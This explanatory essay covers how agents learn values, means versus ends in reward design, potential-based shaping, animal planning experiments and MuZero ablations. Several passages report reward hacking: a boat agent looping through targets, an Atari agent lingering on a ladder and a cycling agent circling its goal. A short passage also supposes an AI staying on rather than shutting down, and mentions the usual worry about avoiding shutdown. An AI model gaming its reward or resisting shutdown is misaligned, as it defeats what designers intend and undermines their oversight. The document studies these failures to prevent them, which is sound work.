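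Suppose the agent receives a state's value as a reward on every step it spends in that state. Standing at the door with the key then brings 1 per step, which adds up to 10 if the agent stays forever and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking through the door brings 1 and ends the run, so the best policy is to stand there forever and never take the gem. This happens even though every value is correct, unlike in the previous section, where the agent that waited at the locked door had a faulty value function.

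Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that mixing even a little value into reward can cause this kind of failure. Their example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward $M$. In each state the agent can choose "move" or "stay". Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$, so the agent usually waits there for a long time. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state.

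Performance is the average reward per step over an endless run. An agent that always moves does best, with an average of $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$. An agent that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the best policy spends about 98% of its time in the common state and averages 0.97 per step. Suppose the agent instead gets a false reward of $M/20 = 5$ at the instrumental goal, and the other rewards are unchanged. By the false measure, staying there earns 5 per step, while always moving earns only 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1 per step.

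Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation, $\beta$, as the share of value in a mixture of reward and value:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ is the reward the agent optimises, and $V_*$ is the correct value function. The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ are there because rescaling all rewards, or shifting them equally, doesn't change which policy is best. With the same numbers as before, and the common state's value set to 0, a mixture with $\beta = 0.1$ looks like this:

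| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 8.8 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.9 |

The instrumental goal is almost as valuable as the terminal goal because the terminal goal is always only one step away. Even a small share of that value outweighs the penalty for being at the instrumental goal. With these numbers, the agent stays there once $\beta$ exceeds about 2%.

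The general theorem covers any fixed minimum degree of conflation. If $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that is best for the mixed reward has a true average of −1. The proof requires $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, which for $\beta = 0.1$ means $\epsilon$ below 0.033 and $M$ above 900. These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary, as the failure at $M = 100$ shows.

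It is so sensitive because, in this environment, the agent can't visit the high-reward state often but can stay as long as it likes in a state with a high value and a reward well below average. The gem agent's corridor has much the same structure if taking the gem ends the run. If the agent could take the gem again on every step, it would gain nothing by standing at the door.

A reward function can reward the steps of a plan as well as its goal. Designers often reward progress because learning from a single distant reward is slow. Reward functions learned from people can also reward steps by mistake. A common method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour, asks which they prefer, and fits a reward function on the assumption that they compare only the rewards within each clip. But someone may prefer a clip of an agent picking up a key because they expect the key to lead to a gem later,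 and the method then assigns reward to picking up the key itself.

Marklund and colleagues model people who judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. They prove that if people compare single steps from the same state, and these comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation ($\beta = 1$). In the three-state example, an agent trained on this reward gets −1 per step whenever $M$ exceeds $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$, which is about 1.01 for $\epsilon = 0.01$. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

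Similar failures have occurred in practice. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, their agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Hand-written rewards have also led to failures. An agent in a boat-racing game earned rewards for hitting targets along the course, and it circled through the same targets without ever finishing the lap. In a 1998 experiment, an agent on a simulated bicycle earned rewards for moving closer to its destination and learned to ride around it.

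Marklund and colleagues add a hypothetical case in which a person wants an AI system to shut itself down. If the system's reward function also rewards steps towards shutdown, the system may have a reason to stay on and repeat those steps. The usual worry is instead that a system will avoid shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal.

The theorems about severe loss apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. The Atari result is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because a learned reward function can have errors other than conflation. In another game, Private Eye, Marklund and colleagues report that the agent seemed to get credit for almost catching a suspect, which they class as a separate fault. In planning agents, the danger depends on how the values are used. Even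 a very high value for a means is harmless if it is correct and the planner counts it once, at the end of a simulation.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Designers can speed up learning with rewards for progress and still avoid this trap. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how, with a method called potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

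$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and gives it back on the next step, whether it leaves or stays. Over a whole run, the discounted gains and losses cancel for every state except the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot change $\Phi(s_0)$, because it is already in $s_0$ when it starts to choose. The bonus lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training language models to use tools, states the same result for single decisions. The bonus lowers the optimal value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions does not change.

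Suppose the designers of the gem agent use the correct values as potentials. The starting square has a potential of 0.59, and the next square on the route has 0.656. A step in the right direction earns $0.9 \times 0.656 - 0.59 = 0$, while waiting earns $0.9 \times 0.59 - 0.59 = -0.059$. Every right action along the route earns 0, and any other action earns less. On the last action, the gem's reward of 1 cancels the loss of the door's potential. The agent can therefore detect each mistake on the next step, and loitering at the door with the key now earns $-0.1$ per step.

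The method also removes the problem in the three-state example. With no discounting and the values in the table as potentials, the agent gets a bonus of 97.1 when it arrives at the instrumental goal but no bonus for staying there, so staying still earns −1 per step. It gets another 1.9 when it reaches the terminal goal and loses 99.0 when it returns to the common state, so the bonuses around the loop add up to zero.

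The guarantee holds even if the potentials are wrong, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that they can also change during training. But for runs that end, the final state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the agent keeps a bonus that should have been subtracted. If a run could time out with the agent at the door, and that final state kept a large enough potential, the agent would prefer to wait there until the run ended.

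The guarantee preserves the best policy but doesn't ensure that the agent will find it. Lo and colleagues, who feed their subgoal values to the learner in this way, warn that bad potentials can steer it away from good actions until it learns to overcome them. They also expect little benefit for methods that learn only from the total reward of a run, because the bonuses cancel out by the end of the run.

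Many bonuses for progress don't have this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, points out that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which behaviour is best. Bonuses that repeat on every step are more dangerous, because they can reward an agent for delaying the finish.

Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Tev* (2026) trains agents on long tasks with rewards for partial progress, so that the training objective distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. It keeps the weaker property that any attempt that passes the final check outscores any attempt that fails. If the final check is sound, an agent can't score higher by collecting credit for progress than by finishing the task. In *TACO*, the bonus has the right form, but the training procedure rescales rewards across groups of attempts. The paper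 therefore presents the theorem as support for the design and claims no guarantee for the whole system.

### Whether a value comes with its reason

Byrnes suspects that the brain has no built-in marker for means and ends. He thinks a thought that appeals to someone as a means goes through the same computation as one that appeals as an end. He cites a survey that asked people whether they valued the existence of beautiful things even where nobody would ever see them, and he finds it interesting that some people would have to stop and think about it. This is weak evidence for his view, because people may be unable to report a distinction that their brains make.

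Animal experiments test the claim more directly. Rigoli describes a study by John Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a drug that made the rats ill. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, even though the sugar water was no longer worth having. The cue had become worth working for in itself, as an instrumental preference would require.

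The order in which an animal learns can affect whether a cue keeps its value. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022) compares two procedures that both teach an animal that a tone comes before a light and that the light comes before food. If the animal learns the light-food pairing first, it usually keeps responding to the tone after the food has lost its value. If it learns the tone-light pairing first, its response to the tone falls along with the food's value.

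Byrnes's rule of thumb for credit assignment fits this pattern. If the animal learns that the light predicts food before it hears the tone, the light is already attractive when the tone appears, so the tone can take on some of its value. If the tone and light are paired first, the light is still neutral, and the animal has to work out the tone's importance later by linking the tone to the light and the light to food. The pattern has exceptions. Presenting the tone and the light together, or using two cues of the same kind, can make the response to the first cue depend on the second even when the animal learned about the food first.

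The brain can store a value without its reason, but it may still record the reason elsewhere. Rigoli cites work by Kathryn Burke and colleagues, who found that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, affected rats' pursuit of a cue as a means to food but not their pursuit of it for its own sake. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* reports brain-imaging studies in which people showed separate error signals for a subgoal and for the overall goal. These findings make Byrnes's claim doubtful for the brain as a whole, though it remains plausible for a single stored value.

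In the phone example, Byrnes's hand may also go to his pocket because practice has linked several movements into one unit, which he runs from start to finish without having come to like any of them. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes rats that sometimes pressed a lever and went to the food tray as a single sequence. Those sequences were less sensitive to a fall in the food's value than lever presses on their own. This doesn't explain the behavior of Parkinson's rats, because the lever press was a new action that they learned in order to see the cue.

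AI systems need not mix means and ends, even if brains do. Byrnes suggests that an AI could attach to each valued concept a record of how it became valuable. In his own case, one link would run from an innate drive to Twitter, and another from Twitter to reaching for the phone. He expects that such links won't affect what the system does, but they could help people interpret it. He doesn't know whether the idea would work.

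Recording why a state has its value would be easy in a planner with explicit subgoals. When goal-space planning computes the key's value, it also finds which next subgoal produced the maximum, so it could store "for the gem" beside the value of 0.81. If the gem disappeared, the next round of planning would reduce the key's value to 0. A neural network makes this much harder. Each update changes weights that many states share, so a state's value can depend on thousands of unrelated updates, and a log of them would hardly explain that value. If the record had no effect on behaviour, as Byrnes expects, it could list the gem as the agent's only reason for wanting the key while the agent kept collecting keys in buildings with no gems.

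## Evidence from animals and people

Brains use learned values to guide new plans, and psychologists have long tested animals much as removing the gems would test the gem agent. In most of these experiments, researchers teach an animal what leads to what, change what the result is worth, and record what the animal does before a new reward can teach it anything. Like the gem agent, the animal should adjust at once if it plans, and only gradually if it relies on stored values.

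### Learning a maze without food

*Tell me why* recounts a 1930 experiment in which Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of T-shaped junctions. One group found food at the end from the first day and steadily got faster. A second never found food and improved little. The third found no food until the eleventh day, after which it overtook the first group. These rats had evidently learned the layout during the ten days without food, which psychologists call latent learning.

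The result was hard to explain with the stimulus-response theories of the time, in which experience only strengthens the links between situations and movements. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), supporters of these theories often compared the process to a telephone switchboard. The main difficulty in explaining the result by stored values is how quickly the rats' behavior changed. The maze had 14 junctions and each rat ran it once a day, so the simplest temporal-difference rule would have needed about two weeks to carry value from the food back to the first junction. Faster rules credit every turn on a successful run, including the wrong turns that the rats were still making on day eleven.

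The unfed rats did have some reward, though, since getting out of the maze was worth a little to them. They may also have stored something other than values. An animal could keep, for each place, a forecast of where it usually goes next and later. This is called the successor representation, and *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) shows how it produces values. In simplified form,

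$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

where $M(s,s')$ is the discounted number of visits to place $s'$ that the animal expects after starting at $s$, and $R(s')$ is the reward there. If the food box is 14 steps from the start and $\gamma = 0.9$, the forecast for that box is $0.9^{14} = 0.23$. When food worth 1 appears in the box, the value of the start jumps from 0 to 0.23, and the animal has simulated nothing.

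A successor representation's forecast depends on how the animal was moving when it learned. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) uses this to explain why the benefit of exploring a maze beforehand varies with how the rats explored it. So latent learning shows that rats learn more than rewarded movements, but it doesn't show that they search through possible routes.

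A shortcut would be better evidence, because the rat would be taking a route it had never used. In the most famous case, from 1946, Tolman and colleagues trained rats on a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and offered new paths leading in different directions. They reported that the rats most often chose a path that led towards the food. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, pooled the later attempts and found that the result replicates poorly, with little evidence of shortcutting.

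### Making the food repellent

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested how rats respond when a food reward loses its value. The rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The researchers then made one kind repellent by giving the rats a nausea-inducing drug after they ate it. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced nothing. Rats averse to the pellets they had earned pressed less than rats averse to the free pellets. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference. Lever pressing had never led to illness in either group, so the rats must have connected the lever with a particular pellet and the pellet with its new value.

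Long training can remove this sensitivity. In a 1982 study by Adams, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after the pellets lost their value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The usual explanation is habit formation, which can also produce the instrumental preferences described in the previous section. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) suggest another possible explanation, that the well-trained rat still predicts the outcome but less precisely. Over many repetitions, its prediction may blur from one particular pellet to "tasty food", so an aversion to that pellet no longer applies.

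The effect of long training is also hard to reproduce in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce inflexible habits by overtraining human volunteers.

Satiety is a gentler way to lower the value of food. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, taught rats that a cue came before food and then let them eat their fill. The cue immediately triggered less dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, although the rats had not yet experienced the cue followed by food while full. Many theories treat brief changes in dopamine as the brain's temporal-difference error, calculated from stored values. In the simplest versions of those theories, satiety should not yet have changed the response to the cue.

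But a rat has often eaten while nearly full, so its stored values could already depend on fullness. Dayan and Berridge point out that this is a general problem with hunger experiments. To rule out this explanation, researchers need to test the animal in a bodily state it has never been in.

### A repellent cue that became attractive

Laboratory rats get plenty of salt, so a severe shortage is new to them. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with a metal lever that came out of the wall with a sound, just before a tube squirted salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was three times as salty as seawater. A second lever came before sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings of the first lever with salt, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and some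 pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of salt deficiency. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Once their sodium levels had recovered, their attraction to the salt lever partly turned back into repulsion, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the test day.

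If the rats' brains had stored only a value for the lever, that value would have been negative, because every earlier experience with it had been unpleasant. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats had learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, separately from how bad that taste had been, so their brains could evaluate the taste based on the body's current state. Dayan and Berridge call this model-based because it relies on predicting a specific outcome.

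Dayan and Berridge admit that this is an odd sort of model-based evaluation. A planner normally looks up what the predicted outcome is worth, but these rats had only bad memories to look up. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) had described the change with a factor $\kappa$ for the state of the body and brain. In one version, the brain adds $\log \kappa$ to the remembered reward, so a memory worth −1 stays at −1 when $\kappa = 1$ but becomes about +2 when $\kappa = 20$. This reproduces the size of the change but, as Dayan and Berridge acknowledge, doesn't explain how the brain computes it. The brain also needs some way to apply the factor to the salt lever and not to the lever that predicts nothing.

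The new value may have come from innate wiring. In *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Steven Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a rule that salt is good when the body is short of it, so the learned part of the brain only has to signal to them that salt is coming. This fits an older finding, cited by Dayan and Berridge, that rats can revalue what they have learned about salt even after their neocortex has been removed.

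Unlike the gem agent, the rats could apparently use part of their reward function to evaluate a predicted outcome and get a value they had never received before. If so, they did not infer the value of salt from past rewards, and the study gives no reason to expect an artificial agent to make such an inference.

Stored values could even explain the result, provided the brain stores several. In *Reward Bases* (2024), the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward, and the body's needs determine how much each one counts:

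$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

Suppose the lever has a stored salt value of 1. If the weight $m$ for salt changes from −1 to +1, the lever immediately goes from repellent to attractive. The brain would still need an innate rule for setting the weight in a state it had never been in. Byrnes also mentions the possibility that the rats had sometimes eaten slightly salty food while slightly short of salt, and generalised from that.

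The experiment thus rules out a single stored value per cue, but it involves no plan, because the lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced salt.

### Rats that had to taste first

Rats often fail to make the same adjustment when they have to act to get the outcome. In an experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that Byrnes describes, hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave them sugar water and pulling a chain gave them food pellets. The researchers then tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats used the two about equally, although a thirsty rat ought to prefer the lever.

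Other rats had first drunk sugar water while thirsty, in sessions with no lever or chain. In the test they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. They had never pressed it while thirsty, so they must have combined what they had separately learned, that the lever gives sugar water and that sugar water is good when thirsty. This is good evidence that learned values can guide a new combination of steps. But the rats had to learn the outcome's value by experience, which is why Dickinson and Balleine call the process incentive learning.

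Distance from the outcome seems to matter. In one of Balleine's experiments, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing a lever for food when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to the food tray. Byrnes suggests that predictions about the body, such as nausea or salivation, fade if the outcome is even a few seconds or steps away, while a general prediction of value extends much further. In the salt study, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew, so the prediction of salt was still strong. Byrnes illustrates this with a story from Dickinson, who ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick while on holiday in Sicily. The next day Dickinson happily set out to find more watermelon, and felt ill only when he got close to the stalls.

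Dayan and Berridge also report a suggestion by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues that the rat's planner does compute the new value, but with too much uncertainty in an unfamiliar state to override habits until a taste reduces that uncertainty. If so, the rats may have inferred the new value, and the experiments show only that they didn't act on it.

Experience with a similar drink can replace tasting the drink itself. When experimenters used weaker sugar water, rats adjusted their behavior without having drunk it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine think the rats could do this because it tasted enough like plain water, which they had often drunk when thirsty. An artificial agent's value function likewise depends on how similar a new outcome is to those it has learned from.

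Some behaviour that looks like planning to get salt is not planning. In 1983 Dickinson and Nicholas trained rats in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the others it was the reverse. When the researchers made the rats short of salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often, although for the second group it had only ever led to plain water. Without that group, the experiment would have looked like successful planning. How much the rats pressed depended on how often they had met salt water in the cage. Byrnes's explanation is that the cage itself reminded them of salt and made them readier to do anything.

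### Untasted foods and changed sequences

People can put a value on things they have never experienced. In 2013 Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens asked volunteers in a brain scanner to value new foods, each a combination of two familiar ones. The brain's response to an item tends to be weaker when the previous item activated the same cells, and the researchers used this effect to find out which memories were active together. People seemed to activate the memories of both ingredients at once in the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex.

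This is close to the case of the pearl, an outcome that has never brought any reward. But both ingredients had well-established values, and a person could score the mixture by averaging those values without imagining how it would taste. That average could be wrong, since two pleasant ingredients can make a disgusting dish. The scans show how people may build a value for something new, but they don't show how accurate that value is.

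Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested how people update values they already have. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes a task of this type. People first learn two sequences of three pictures, A–B–C, which ends in a reward of 10 points, and D–E–F, which ends in 1 point. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards swapped (C gives 1 and F gives 10) or the last pictures swapped (B leads to F and E leads to C). Finally, they choose whether to start at A or D, neither of which they have seen since the change.

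In both cases D is now the better start. What people choose depends on what they have stored:

| What the person uses | Rewards trade places | Last pictures trade places |
|---|---|---|
| A stored value for each picture | Still chooses A | Still chooses A |
| A stored forecast of later pictures | Switches to D | Still chooses A |
| A model of single steps, searched when choosing | Switches to D | Switches to D |

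The forecast is wrong in the right-hand column because the entry for A still lists C. The person has not gone through A again, so nothing has corrected the entry.

Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences. They take this as evidence that people rely partly on stored forecasts and so are only semi-flexible. A planner that had learned the new sequences less well than the new rewards would show a similar gap, so the result doesn't exclude planning. But it does weaken the devaluation experiments as evidence for planning. Adams and Dickinson changed the pellet's value but not its connection with the lever, so a rat with a stored forecast would also have passed their test.

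### The dispute over ravens

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, gave five hand-raised ravens two tasks that ravens don't face in the wild. In one, the birds learned that a certain stone opened a box containing food. In the other, they learned to trade a token with a person for food. Later, in a different place, they could choose from a tray with the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the trader came back 15 minutes after the choice.

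Each bird did one or both tasks, for a total of eight first trials. The birds picked the useful object in all eight and used it in six. The probability of picking correctly all eight times by chance is one in 65,536. Over the whole experiment, they chose the token 143 times out of 144. With a delay of 17 hours, they still succeeded in about nine out of ten trials.

The researchers then added a small piece of food to the tray. The ravens chose the tool or token over the food in about 73% of trials when they had to wait 15 minutes to use it, and in every trial when they could use it almost immediately. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that if the birds simply liked the object, the delay should have made no difference.

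Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the same procedure with a learner that cannot imagine the future. It stores a value $v$ for each action towards an object and a value $w$ for the object or situation itself, and updates both from what comes next:

$$\Delta v = \alpha\,(u' + w' - v), \qquad \Delta w = \alpha\,(u' + w' - w)$$

Here $u'$ is the inborn value of the next situation and $w'$ is its learned value. The second equation is the temporal-difference rule without discounting.

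A rough calculation with Lind's settings shows why the first trials prove so little. The learning rate is 0.2, food is worth 6, and every action starts with a value of 1. The ravens had traded the token 35 times before the test, which raises the value of taking it to almost 6. Five unrewarded encounters with the useless objects lower the value of taking those to 0.33. In Lind's model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{v}$, so the chance of picking the token from the tray is

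$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6} + 3e^{0.33}} \approx 0.99$$

That is about the rate at which the real ravens chose it.

Lind also suggests why the birds did better when they could use the object immediately. Those trials came last, after many more rewarded choices, and each correct choice in them led straight to food. The simulated birds also improved in these trials. When Lind removed the stored values of objects and kept only those of actions, the model failed, so the simplest kind of learning can't explain the results.

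Lind's simulated birds chose the tool less often than the real ravens did. They also almost never took the small piece of food instead of the token, whereas the real ravens took it in about a quarter of the trials with a delay. Lind claims only that nobody can rule out associative learning as a full explanation. In a reply to other critics, Osvath and Kabadayi had defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. The simulated birds meet that definition, which suggests that the definition is too loose to settle whether the ravens planned.

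It is unclear whether birds that hide food do so by planning ahead. In a well-known experiment, scrub jays learned which food they would get for breakfast in each of two compartments, and in the evening they tended to hide in each compartment the food it would lack. A related finding, that scrub jays store food where they expect to get no breakfast, did not replicate in Canada jays, according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025). *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (2023) reproduces the results of 28 experiments, including planning studies, with a model that learns by association and does not simulate the future.

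To show planning, an animal or program therefore has to do something that its history of reinforced steps would not produce. Lind recommends testing without rewards, so that the subject learns nothing from the test. The useful object should also have been rewarded no more than the alternatives, unlike the token in the raven experiments. Testing soon after learning is better than testing after a delay because, as Dayan and Berridge note, the brain may use its model to retrain stored values during rest or sleep. Programs that use the Dyna method also retrain stored values with a model.

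In 2020 Markus Boeckle and colleagues found partial evidence that New Caledonian crows can plan for a specific future tool use. The crows saw one of two baited devices, chose from several objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. They picked the right tool for the device they had seen and ignored tools that had been useful before. But they could have been following a stored rule for each device, such as "after the first box, take the stick". To rule this out, the researchers would have to let the crows discover that each device now needed the other's tool, then offer the choice before any crow had got food by using the new pairing.

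## Evidence from trained planning programs

In a planning program, unlike in a crow, researchers can switch off the planner, replace the learned world model with a perfect simulator, or remove the learned policy, and then measure what changes. Several teams have done this with MuZero.

### How MuZero searches

MuZero encodes observations with a representation function $h$, simulates actions with a dynamics function $g$, and evaluates latent states with a prediction function $f$:

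$$z^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (\hat r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (P^k, \hat v^k) = f(z^k)$$

Here $o$ stands for an observation, $z$ for a latent state and $P$ for the policy's probabilities, and the superscript $k$ counts imagined steps. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe how the program combines these functions into a tree search. Each simulation starts at the current state and works down a tree of imagined actions. At every state it takes the action with the highest

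$$Q(z,a) + c\,P(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average score of earlier simulations through that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P$ is the probability that the policy gives the action, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. When a simulation reaches an untried action, it adds one new state to the tree and stops. The value function estimates the rewards after that state, and the program uses this estimate and the predicted rewards to update every $Q$ along the path. After the last simulation, the program tends to choose the action it has tried most often.

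The policy therefore strongly affects which plans get a score at all. Suppose the gem agent searches in this way and its policy gives the first step towards the key a probability of 1%. If all actions look equally good so far, the search first tries that step after nearly 100 simulations. If a familiar action already has a $Q$ of 1 and the untried step counts as 0, it takes almost 5,000 simulations. MuZero ran 50 simulations per decision in Atari games and 800 in board games.

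MuZero trains all three functions together. It feeds five real actions in sequence through the dynamics function and compares the predictions at each step with targets for reward, policy and value. The policy target is the share of the search's simulations that took each action. The value target is the final result in board games, and the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of later rewards in Atari games.

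With no knowledge of the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and it beat the best earlier program in 42 of 57 Atari games. It trained on Go with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but its play kept improving with up to ten seconds. Because games of Go soon reach positions that no player has seen before, this is strong evidence that learned values and a learned model can extend to new sequences of moves under fixed rules. Opponents trained to find a Go program's mistakes are a harder test, though. In Atari, more search stopped helping at about 100 simulations, and the policy did well with no search.

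### What a value-equivalent model leaves out

MuZero's latent state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen. The aim is a value-equivalent model, which gives correct predictions of reward and value, whatever else it ignores. Formally, a model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if, for every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in those sets, and from every state,

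$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^k v(s_k)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{world}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^k v(s_k)\Big]$$

when the agent follows $\pi$ for $k$ steps. As $k$ grows without limit, $v$ drops out, and the model only has to give the right value for each policy in the set.

Planning is guaranteed to find the best behaviour only if the set includes every deterministic policy, but MuZero learns only from what its own policies have done. A model with no concept of keys gives the correct value for every policy that never takes a key to a door with a gem behind it. That includes every policy the gem agent has followed, but not the plan it needs.

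He et al. measured how far MuZero falls short of value equivalence. They tested it on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the discounted rewards the model predicted with those the task returned.

When the agents followed their usual behaviour, the model's error was close to zero over short horizons but kept growing up to the longest horizon tested, ten steps (five in Breakout). The researchers then checked every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. Further training seemed to strengthen this pattern, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

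He and colleagues also used each saved model to evaluate the policies that the same agent followed earlier and later in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the agent's later policies. This matters for new plans, because if the model does not rate a better policy as better, the search will not find it, however long it runs. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

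### Searching without the learned policy

To find out what the policy contributes, He and colleagues removed its guidance from the search by giving every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the value function with random simulated play, so the results depended mainly on the world model. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some extent but did far worse than the same search with a perfect model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

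Restoring the policy let planning with enough simulations beat the policy acting alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than a perfect model allowed. Measurements in Cart Pole suggest that this was because the policy guided the search toward actions that the model predicted more accurately. In Breakout, planning still couldn't beat the policy. The complete MuZero, which includes the value function, did, so the value function was probably responsible for the gain there.

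That experiment tests the model but not the value function. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) did nearly the reverse in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They gave trained MuZero agents a perfect simulator and a breadth-first search, which tries all actions equally and chooses using the value function alone, and performance collapsed. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations let an agent see the result of each action and take the one with the highest value. Agents that did this scored far below agents that just followed their policy.

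This probably happens because the value function is least accurate for the results of actions that the policy seldom takes. The search evaluates all of these results, so one serious overestimate is enough to make it choose a bad action. A perfect model would not prevent this, because the error is in the values.

Both experiments indicate that MuZero's model and values are most reliable near the behaviour that produced the training data. The policy keeps the search close to that behaviour, which makes the search's scores more accurate but its plans less original. When such a planner's policy gives fetching the key a low probability, the search is therefore less likely to find that plan, but also less likely to rely on inaccurate scores.

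### How much planning adds

Hamrick and colleagues also tested where planning helps by training versions of MuZero that used tree search for some purposes and not for others. The eight tasks were Go on a small board, Sokoban, three Atari-style games and control of three simulated bodies. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is that of the complete program.

| Where the agent uses tree search | Median score |
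|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. In a separate comparison that left out Go, fully trained agents scored only 7.4 percentage points higher with search than without it. Search at test time helped much only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Raising the number of simulations to 625 brought the median score 4.7 points below the normal program's.

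The agents faced the tasks they had trained on, so their policies had already learned most of what search could find. These figures therefore leave open whether planning helps with new plans. A better test trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a small version of Pac-Man, and then had them play in new mazes. Search with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they fell sharply. A perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores still levelled off well below those of an agent trained on the new mazes.

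Hamrick and colleagues point out that search failed without good values or a good policy to guide it, but that if the values or policy already work in a new maze, it isn't clear what the model adds.

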